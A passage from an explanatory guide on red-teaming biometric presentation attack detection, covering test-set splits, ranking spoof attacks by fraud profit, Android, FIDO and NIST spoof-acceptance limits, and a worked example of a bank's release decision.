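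IARPA's *Odin* (2021), a one-page summary, says the programme's methods met or exceeded its research goals, but doesn't give the rates they achieved or separate known attacks from unknown ones. Bhagi's *Sensors and Sensibility* reports one team's results. In a three-week test at Johns Hopkins, systems from the University of Southern California were 100% accurate for faces, 99.36% for irises and 99.08% for fingerprints. The article doesn't give the false alarm rate, so it doesn't show whether these systems met the target.

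*OCT Fingerprints* (2019) uses the 0.2% false alarm rate. It reports that, on Odin data, a fingerprint system detected 98.63% of attacks in one test round and 100% in another. Each round had only about 75 attack images, and the researchers didn't hold out an attack species. Loki's work was to be classified, and the public summary names only the developers and the two testing organisations.

Odin's apparent success is compatible with the poor results that Boyd and colleagues published a year later. The Southern California team built new sensors that recorded several wavelengths of light, while Boyd and colleagues tested software on ordinary near-infrared images. Better sensors may well help more against unknown attacks than better training does, but the public results are too limited to establish this.

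### Should the developers train on the red team's attacks?

After a successful red team exercise, the company has thousands of images of attacks that beat its PAD. The developers will want to train on them, and it would be hard to justify withholding data that could protect customers just to reserve it for testing. The winner of a 2020 iris competition missed nearly 60% of attacks. Boyd and colleagues later trained D-NetPAD on their much larger collection, which included several of the competition's attack types, and it missed only 12% of the same attacks.

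Once a model has been trained on the successful attacks, they are no longer a fair test of it, as with Apple's Hollywood masks. Training on known attacks can even make unknown ones harder to detect. Anand and colleagues found that light retraining cut one foundation model's D-EER from 7.27% to 1.79% on a new dataset with familiar kinds of attack. But when they left synthetic irises out of the training data, light retraining raised another model's D-EER on synthetic irises from 34.82% to 49.74%.

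PAD may also learn to recognize the red team instead of the attack. If the same two operators wear every mask, the model could base its rejections on their hair and necks. It would then get excellent results on those masks but still let in a fraudster with different hair. To prevent this, the team should record genuine presentations by the same operators, in the same rooms and on the same phones, so that the operator, room and phone don't distinguish attacks from genuine presentations.

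Another option is to train on genuine faces only and treat anything unusual as an attack. Huang, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *SLIP*, argue that models trained on both genuine faces and attacks easily overfit to the attacks they have seen. On one test, their method accepted 12.36% of attacks (APCER) and rejected 16.8% of genuine faces (BPCER), which was better than earlier methods of this kind. But few banks would accept a system that turned away one genuine customer in six, so training on attacks still seems worthwhile.

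To check whether the new data is doing harm, the developers can run the leave-one-species-out test before and after adding it. If results on the left-out species get worse, PAD has become better at recognising the red team's attacks at the expense of others.

### Dividing the data

A reasonable compromise is to give the developers some of the attacks and withhold the rest for testing. The team has to make this split before any training begins. Splitting the images at random isn't enough, because pictures of the same mask would end up in both sets. Jaiswal and colleagues split their data by person, with 215 people for training, 57 for validation and 137 for testing. That stops a model from doing well by remembering faces, but every attack type in their test set was also in the training data.

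A stricter split also uses different species and instrument makers for development and testing. Each maker has their own materials, equipment and habits, which PAD may learn. Suppose a team has 12 species, 55 people to copy and six instrument makers. It gives the developers instruments of eight species, copied from 40 of the people by four of the makers. The other four species, 15 people and two makers are reserved for a sequestered test set, which has three parts. The results in the last column are invented too.

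| Part of the test set | Species | People copied | Makers | APCER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New people | The 8 in training | 15 new | The 4 in training | 2% |
| New people and makers | The 8 in training | The same 15 | 2 new | 9% |
| Everything new | 4 new | The same 15 | 2 new | 30% |

Each part adds one kind of novelty, so the team can see where PAD fails. New makers raise APCER by seven points, which suggests that PAD has partly learnt the original makers' habits. New species add another 21 points. Some of that increase could be because the four sequestered species are harder to detect, so the team should put easy and difficult species on both sides of the split. Training and testing should also use different rooms and different operators to present the fakes.

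With one instrument for each combination of person and species, the test set needs 120 instruments for each of the first two parts and 60 for the last, or 300 in all. The team can afford that many prints and videos but not that many custom masks, so for masks it may have to settle for a few people and a less precise result.

Somebody outside the development team should hold the sequestered set, run the tests and tell the developers only the overall rates. Even those rates leak information if the developers ask for them too often. Suppose they submit 20 versions of PAD that all have a true APCER of 5%, and the tester makes 300 independent attack attempts on each. The best of the 20 will typically have an observed APCER of about 2.7%, purely by luck. The tester should therefore limit the number of runs and record every one.

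When a sequestered species exposes a serious weakness, the developers will need examples of it to fix the problem. The team should then move that species permanently into the training data and make a new one to replace it in the test set.

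## Deciding whether to release, and checking the decision afterwards

By the end of testing, the company has a list of attacks that worked and, ideally, an explanation for each. It probably can't fix every weakness before the launch date, so somebody has to decide which ones the developers must fix first and which ones the company can accept if it limits what a face or fingerprint unlocks.

### Ranking the findings

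Success rate alone is a poor way to rank attacks, because one that works on 8% of tries can do more damage than one that works on 30%. The team also has to consider attack potential, how easily someone could repeat the attack on another victim, and what the attacker would gain. These findings for the banking app are invented.

| Attack | Success rate | Effort | Repeating it on another customer | Gain |
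|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed photograph, through the rule that ignores PAD when the match score is above 95 | 135 of 150 (90%) | Basic | Print another photograph | Up to $500 in transfers |
| Injected deepfake at account opening | 12 of 150 (8%) | Expert to develop, layman to repeat | Run the software on another stolen photograph | An account with a $2,000 overdraft |
| Replayed video at sign-in | 24 of 150 (16%) | Basic | Obtain video of that customer | Up to $500 in transfers |
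| Custom mask at sign-in | 45 of 150 (30%) | Moderate | Make another mask | Up to $500 in transfers |

The photograph comes first because it almost always works and anybody can repeat it, although each success gains less than a deepfake account would. To compare the deepfake with the mask, the team can estimate what a fraud group would earn:

profit = N(pG − c) − F

Here N is the number of victims, p the chance of success against each, G the gain from a success, c the cost per victim and F the cost of developing the attack. Suppose the deepfake costs $20,000 to develop and $20 per victim. Against 1,000 victims, the group makes 1,000 × (0.08 × 2,000 − 20) − 20,000 = $120,000. If a mask costs $1,000, the group loses at least $500 on every victim, even if the mask always works. The deepfake therefore ranks well above the mask.

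These inputs are guesses, so the formula is better for ordering findings than for forecasting losses. It also leaves out attackers who don't want money. A jealous partner who wants to read somebody's bank statements will accept losing money on the attack. The video ranks above the mask for this attacker too, because the partner probably already has a video of the victim.

### What each remedy costs

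| Remedy | Where it helps most | Cost to genuine users |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining PAD | Fakes that leave traces in the data the sensor already records | Possibly more false rejections, sometimes only for certain people or phones |
| A new sensor | Whole categories of fake, such as flat prints and screens | A more expensive device, and no help for owners of old ones |
| A stricter threshold | Fakes that only just get through | More false rejections at every sign-in |
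| Fewer attempts | Repeated tries against one person | More lockouts |
| A second factor | Attackers who have a fake but not the PIN or the registered phone | Extra time, forgotten PINs |
| Barring the biometric from payments | Thieves who want money | A PIN or fingerprint for each payment |

A stricter threshold can reject more genuine users than people expect. If the bank has 200,000 sign-ins a day, raising BPCER from 1% to 3% means 4,000 more rejections every day.

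Cutting the limit from five attempts to three lowers the replayed video's chance of getting in from 58% to 41%, assuming independent tries. The lower limit doesn't affect a fraud group that tries each account only once. With a BPCER of 12% in the dark, genuine users would fail three times in a row in about one in 580 sign-ins, compared with one in 40,000 for five failures in a row. Actual lockouts would be more common, because a user who fails in a dark room is still in the dark when they try again.

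A new sensor isn't always necessary. Which? reports that Google's Pixel 8, 9 and 10 reach Android's highest biometric class using a two-dimensional system and machine learning. A bank can't replace its customers' cameras, but it can refuse to offer face sign-in on phones that fail its tests.

A second factor helps only if the attacker doesn't have it, and a thief may have watched the owner type the PIN. Android's Identity Check addresses this by requiring a biometric for certain sensitive actions outside trusted places, according to Mobile ID World's *Android Broadens Identity Check Coverage and Updates Theft Protection Controls*. A weak biometric would undermine that protection.

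Barring a weak biometric from payments is common. Apple is adding face unlock to the iPhone Duo, a foldable phone with no room for Face ID's depth sensors. Biometric Update's *Apple adds limited facial unlock to foldable iPhone without Face ID* and Welch's *Apple adds camera-based face unlock to iPhone Duo, addressing key drawback* (2026) both report that owners must still use Touch ID, Apple's fingerprint reader, for Apple Pay and stored passwords. Face unlock also turns off after 45 minutes of inactivity, according to Biometric Update. The US Defense Department has a stricter rule for work-only Samsung phones, as reproduced in STIG Viewer's *Samsung Android 16 COBO Security Technical Implementation Guide* (2026). It permits only biometrics that the phone's Common Criteria evaluation covered, even for unlocking the screen.

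Removing a biometric altogether creates a security risk too. Google's *Lockscreen and authentication improvements in Android 11* (2020) says that screen lock use is on average 20% higher on devices that offer biometrics. Those devices may differ in other ways, such as price, so biometrics may not account for the whole difference. But some owners who lost face unlock would probably use no lock at all, and a thief could then open their phones without needing a photograph of the owner.

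### Pass marks from Android, FIDO and NIST

A company can base its limits on published ones, such as Android's. Android sorts biometrics into three classes, based partly on the spoof acceptance rate (SAR) and partly on whether the phone protects the biometric data if an attacker compromises the operating system. The table combines Android's limits with the permissions in the Android Open Source Project's *Biometrics*.

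| | Class 3 (formerly Strong) | Class 2 (formerly Weak) | Class 1 (formerly Convenience) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAR, all species | Up to 7% | Up to 20% | Up to 30% |
| SAR, Level A species | Up to 7% | Up to 20% | Up to 30% |
| SAR, Level B species | Up to 20% | Up to 30% | Up to 40% |
| SAR, any one species | Up to 40% | Up to 40% | Up to 40% |
| Longest time before the phone asks for a PIN, pattern or password | 72 hours | 24 hours, or 4 hours idle | 24 hours, or 4 hours idle |
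| Unlocks the screen | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Signs users in to apps through BiometricPrompt, Android's standard sign-in window | Yes | Yes | No |
| Releases cryptographic keys from Keystore, Android's protected store | Yes | No | No |

Every class also limits the false accept rate to 1 in 50,000 and the false reject rate to 10%. Classes 1 and 2 fall back to the PIN after three failed attempts. The permissions matter because a payment app can require a Keystore key before it approves a payment. According to Biometric Update, face unlock on Galaxy phones is only Class 2, so it can't authenticate passkeys, the cryptographic keys that replace passwords on many websites.

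A phone can be Class 3 even if it often accepts one species of fake. If it accepts one of eight Level B species on 40% of tries and no other fakes, its SAR is 5% for Level B and lower overall, assuming equal numbers of tries with each species. Android strongly recommends a SAR of no more than 7% for any one species in Class 3, but doesn't require it.

The FIDO Alliance applies its limit to each species separately, so the same phone would fail. The limit has also changed several times. In January 2018, a draft of the requirements set it at 20% for most species and 50% for the rest. The 2020 version lowered it to 7%. In 2021, the Alliance introduced two levels, with limits of 15% and 7%, and in 2022 it began replacing them with grades called BioLevels. The label "FIDO certified" could therefore mean different things depending on the certificate's date and grade.

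The authentication volume of NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (SP 800-63B-4, 2025) requires PAD ("SHALL") for face recognition but only recommends it ("SHOULD") for fingerprints and irises. It also recommends an IAPAR below 0.07 for all three. It bans voice comparison for authentication. A biometric must be used together with a physical authenticator, such as a registered phone, and users must always have a non-biometric alternative.

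An earlier draft was weaker on PAD than the final text. According to a comment by Meier, of the face-verification company FaceTec, the draft only recommended PAD and an IAPAR below 0.15. Meier asked for an IAPAR of 0. Bringer (2024) argued in *Brief comments on 63B-4* that existing tests miss vulnerabilities in the best systems, and that evaluators should search for those vulnerabilities. The final text recommends this kind of security evaluation, but it also changed testing resistance to attacks from a requirement to a recommendation.

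NIST allows more consecutive failed attempts when a system has presentation attack detection (PAD) that meets its criteria. Without such PAD, a user can fail five times before each further attempt is delayed by 30 seconds, and 50 times in total. With it, the limits are 10 and 100. If tries are independent, a fake that works on 7% of them has about a 30% chance of success in five tries and 52% in ten. Success is nearly certain in 100 tries, and the 90 delayed attempts take only about 45 minutes. Agencies can set lower limits, and probably should for accounts that hold money.

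Outside assessors can check some of this. The Kantara Initiative, which certifies identity services, has published criteria for NIST's new guidelines, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*. The same site's *Biometric authentication vs AI threats* reports that Android requires independent SAR testing.

### Is 7% strong?

Biometric Update's *Biometrics pros school Google on Android PAD specs* quotes critics who think a biometric should accept closer to 1% of attacks to be called strong. Frances Zelazny, chief executive of the biometrics company Anonybit, called a 7% acceptance rate "very very high", and Jay Meier of FaceTec called the specification "laughably bad". Both companies sell alternatives to the biometrics built into phones. Their complaint still has some merit, because companies increasingly rely on those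 biometrics to unlock passkeys, and a buyer can't tell from the "Class 3" label whether a phone accepts 7% of attacks or 1%.

Mohan explained in 2018 that Google originally chose 7% because most fingerprint systems had a rate of about that, which made it an appropriate starting point for other biometrics. Google could lower the limit as sensors and methods improved. Mohan also acknowledged that the division into strong and weak was a slight oversimplification. In reply to the later criticism, Google said it strongly recommends telling users the class of a biometric and the risk of enabling it, which doesn't explain why the limit should still be 7%.

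Mohan's explanation shows what manufacturers could achieve in 2018, not how much risk is acceptable for a payment. Android Open Source Project's *Android 16 Compatibility Definition* (2025) lists no change to the classes, so the starting point has stayed in place for at least seven years. A lower limit for payments seems reasonable now. A limit of 1% would need larger tests, since showing it with 95% confidence takes 299 independent tries with no successes. No test could demonstrate the IAPAR of 0 that Meier asked NIST for. A more urgent improvement would be for Android to require the 7% limit it now recommends for each species, because an attacker will choose the species that works on 40% of tries.

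### The bank makes a decision

In this invented example, the bank set two conditions for release before testing. The first was that no attack of Basic potential could move money. The second was that a face alone could not approve a payment unless tests showed, with 95% confidence, that replayed video succeeded on fewer than 5% of tries.

The developers delete the rule that let the system ignore presentation attack detection (PAD), retrain PAD on some of the red team's videos and block virtual cameras. The red team then tests the final version with attack instruments it had held back. These imitate different people and come from different makers than the instruments used earlier.

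| Attack | Before | Retest on unseen instruments | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed photograph | 135 of 150 (90%) | 0 of 59, one try per person | Fixed |
| Injected deepfake | 12 of 150 (8%) | 3 of 100 (3%) | Release, with no overdraft for three months |
| Replayed video | 24 of 150 (16%) | 5 of 96 (5%) | Release, with a PIN for every payment |
| Custom mask | 45 of 150 (30%) | 12 of 60 (20%) | Accept, with the same PIN requirement |

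PAD's failure rate fell to 2 in 150 on the videos the developers had trained on, but it was four times as high on unseen videos. After allowing for repeated tries on the same people, the plausible range for unseen videos is about 2% to 14%, so the bank has missed its 5% target. Rather than delay the launch to retrain again, the bank decides that customers can use their face to open the app and see their balance, but not to approve a payment.

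The bank needs a different defence against the deepfake, because the fraud group would choose its own PIN. Removing the overdraft cuts the value of a fake account from $2,000 to perhaps $200. At $20 per attempt and a 3% success rate, the group now loses an average of 20 − 0.03 × 200 = $14 per attempt. The attack would become profitable again if an account were worth more than about $670, so the bank has to check what fraudsters do with the accounts they open. The drawback is that honest new customers must wait three months for an overdraft.

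The bank then writes down the risk that remains:

"Someone with a customer's unlocked phone and good video of the customer may be able to open the app and read the balance. We estimate a 5% chance of success per try, though it could be as high as 14%. A mask is more likely to work but costs far more. This decision covers app version 4.3 and PAD model 19 at a limit of 50. It expires in six months, or earlier if we change the model, the limit or the PIN requirement."

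The bank's head of risk signs the risk acceptance. An expiry date is useful because an accepted risk otherwise tends to stay accepted after everyone has forgotten why.

### Who can stop the release, and what users should know

The person who signs should be able to block the release and shouldn't be responsible for the launch date. It seems better for the red team to report what it found and for the risk owner to decide than to give the team a veto. The team knows the attacks best, but its members may know little about fraud losses or locked-out customers, and a team with a veto will face pressure to soften its findings. If the risk owner ignores a serious finding, the red team should be able to go directly to the board, much as the Navy's Cold War team could go to a senior official outside the submarine programme.

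It is easier to block a release if the company agreed the release conditions before testing. The invented bank, for example, didn't have to argue about whether 5 successes in 96 was good enough. A chief executive who overrides a failed condition should do so in writing and give a reason.

Customers bear part of the risk but have no say in the decision to release. NIST recognises this for sign-in methods it calls restricted, currently only codes sent over the telephone network. An organisation that uses one must offer an unrestricted alternative, give users meaningful notice of the risks, include those risks in its assessment, and plan to replace the method. NIST doesn't put biometrics in this category, but the same conditions would suit a biometric released with a known weakness.

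The notice to users should say what could happen. The Android Open Source Project suggests "A photo of you may unlock your device", which tells a user more than "Less secure than a PIN". T3's *Apple adding face unlock to iPhone Duo at last* quotes Apple's warning from a test version, which says that protection against sophisticated spoofing is weaker and that someone who looks like the owner may be able to unlock the phone. The invented bank could tell customers that somebody with a video of them might see their balance, that payments still need a PIN, and where to turn off face sign-in.

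Some people need protection only occasionally, for example at a protest or during a separation. On Android, they can use lockdown mode, which turns biometrics off until they next enter a PIN, pattern or password. But a warning does not replace a fix, because most users will tap through it.

### The phones that a photograph unlocked

Which? has tested 208 phones since October 2022 and unlocked 133 of them with a printed photograph, which shows how often companies release phones with a basic weakness.

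| Year | Phones that the photograph unlocked |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 53% |
| 2024 | 72% |
| 2025 | 63% |

The trend is uncertain because Which? chose the models, so a year in which it tested more cheap phones could look worse even if no manufacturer had changed anything. Some expensive phones did improve, as the photograph unlocked Samsung's Galaxy S25 range but not the S26.

Which? considers a warning adequate only if it appears prominently during set-up and says that a photograph or a lookalike could unlock the phone. Xiaomi gave an adequate warning on 26 vulnerable phones and Samsung on nine. Motorola and OnePlus together released 27 vulnerable models without a warning that Which? considered adequate.

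The makers mostly replied that face unlock was a convenience. Fairphone said its system was Class 1, which Android bars from financial apps, and that it was reviewing its warnings. Honor said that two-dimensional systems have technical limits and recommended its more expensive models for sensitive uses. Motorola recommended a PIN, password or pattern, and said its phones require one after a restart or four idle hours. OnePlus said users must read a statement about the risks before turning the feature on. Oppo and Nothing didn't comment. Even with these restrictions, a thief who gets past the lock screen can read messages and use the owner's email to reset passwords.

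The tests do not show whether the makers missed the weakness or accepted it. A specific warning at set-up suggests that the maker knew, since somebody had to write it before release. A reply to a journalist is weaker evidence, because a company can call a weakness a deliberate compromise even if it has only just learned of it. The general problem was already public. SecurityBrief UK describes an earlier test in which the Dutch consumer group Consumentenbond unlocked 42 of 110 phones with a photograph.

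Nokia, by contrast, said in 2023 that its own tests with printed pictures had found no issues, according to National Technology News' *Android facial recognition can be ‘easily faked’ with 2D photos*. Which? may have used better prints, other faces or a different software version. Nokia would have needed its test log and one of Which?'s photographs to find out why the results differed.

The makers could settle part of the question by publishing their SAR results. Android has required SAR tests for Class 1 since Android 13, and a phone that accepts printed photographs on more than 40% of tries shouldn't qualify even for that class. Which? counted phones rather than tries, so we can't tell from its figures how many phones exceeded the limit.

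### Bounties and fraud monitoring

A bounty pays outsiders to report attacks. FaceTec (2025) has offered up to $600,000 in total since 2019 for attacks on its face verification, from photographs to injected deepfakes. An attack must be new, reproducible and effective against the latest version, and the claimant must supply a video and a detailed method. FaceTec says nobody has claimed a bounty in more than five years.

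The absence of claims is encouraging, but how much it shows depends on who tried. FaceTec calls participation extensive but gives no number, and a skilled attacker might earn more from fraud. In the bank's example, a deepfake earned $120,000, far more than a $5,000 reward. Buyers have better reason to trust the absence of claims if a company publishes how many people took part and how many serious attempts they made.

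Fraud monitoring covers attackers who don't report anything. It's difficult because the system records a successful spoof as an ordinary sign-in, so the bank has to work back from customers' complaints or look for patterns such as one phone opening many accounts.

When attacks are rare, false alarms also far outnumber real ones. Suppose the bank has 10 million sign-ins a month, 100 of them spoofs, and an alarm that catches 80% of spoofs but goes off for 0.1% of genuine sign-ins. Investigators would get about 10,000 false alarms and 80 real ones. If they investigated only alarms from phones new to the account, which might include 1% of the false alarms and 90% of the real ones, they would have about 100 false alarms and 72 real ones, but they would miss thieves who use the victim's own phone.

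Investigators may not have the face image, because NIST requires services to erase a biometric sample used to activate an authenticator immediately after use. Before release, a company should decide what it may legally keep, and ask customers for consent if it wants images for research.

### Retesting after every change

A release decision covers one version, so the company should retest after any change to PAD, the matcher, the thresholds, the camera or the capture procedure. With passive PAD, the team can first run every stored attack through the new version to see which results have changed. It then presents the most dangerous attacks to a real device again and adds some unseen instruments.

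A certificate can cover a version of the product that is years out of date. FaceTec's list of outside tests includes a presentation attack test of version 6.9.11 in February 2019, and the next test listed is of version 9 in June 2023. FaceTec may have run its own tests in between, but a customer relying on the 2019 letter in 2022 had no outside evidence on that list about the version then current.

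The company also needs a way to withdraw permissions quickly. In the copy of Android's code held by the e Foundation, which maintains a version of Android, a setting can change a sensor's reported strength, and a separate status marks a sensor that is too weak after a downgrade. A bank can build a similar switch into its servers to require a PIN on one phone model within minutes, without waiting for customers to update the app. It should test the switch before release, including whether customers remember their PINs.

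### Learning from attacks the red team missed

When an outsider beats the released product, the team should reproduce the attack on that version and then on the version it originally tested. If the attack works only on the released version, a later change probably caused the problem. If it works on both, the team can use its log to find out why it didn't report the attack.

| What the log shows | Kind of miss | What to change |
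|---|---|---|
| The team never tried this species or condition | Scope | The list of attacks, and the reasons for leaving things out |
| The team tried it, but its version was worse than the outsider's | Skill | The team's members, or the time they get |
| The team's fake was good enough, but it tested too few people, a sensor had failed or somebody miscounted | Measurement | The number of people, the controls or the counting rules |
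| The team reported it and the company accepted it | None | The release decision, if the harm is greater than expected |

When an outsider succeeds with a type of attack that failed for the team, the team can present its old instrument and the outsider's under the same conditions to learn whether its own was poorly made or tested too little. Suppose a team logs no successes in 20 tries with replayed video, all on two people, and an outsider then gets in with a video of somebody else. The team tests its own method on 30 new people and gets in on six of 30 tries. Its videos were good enough, so it needed to test more people, and hiring a better video maker would have wasted money.
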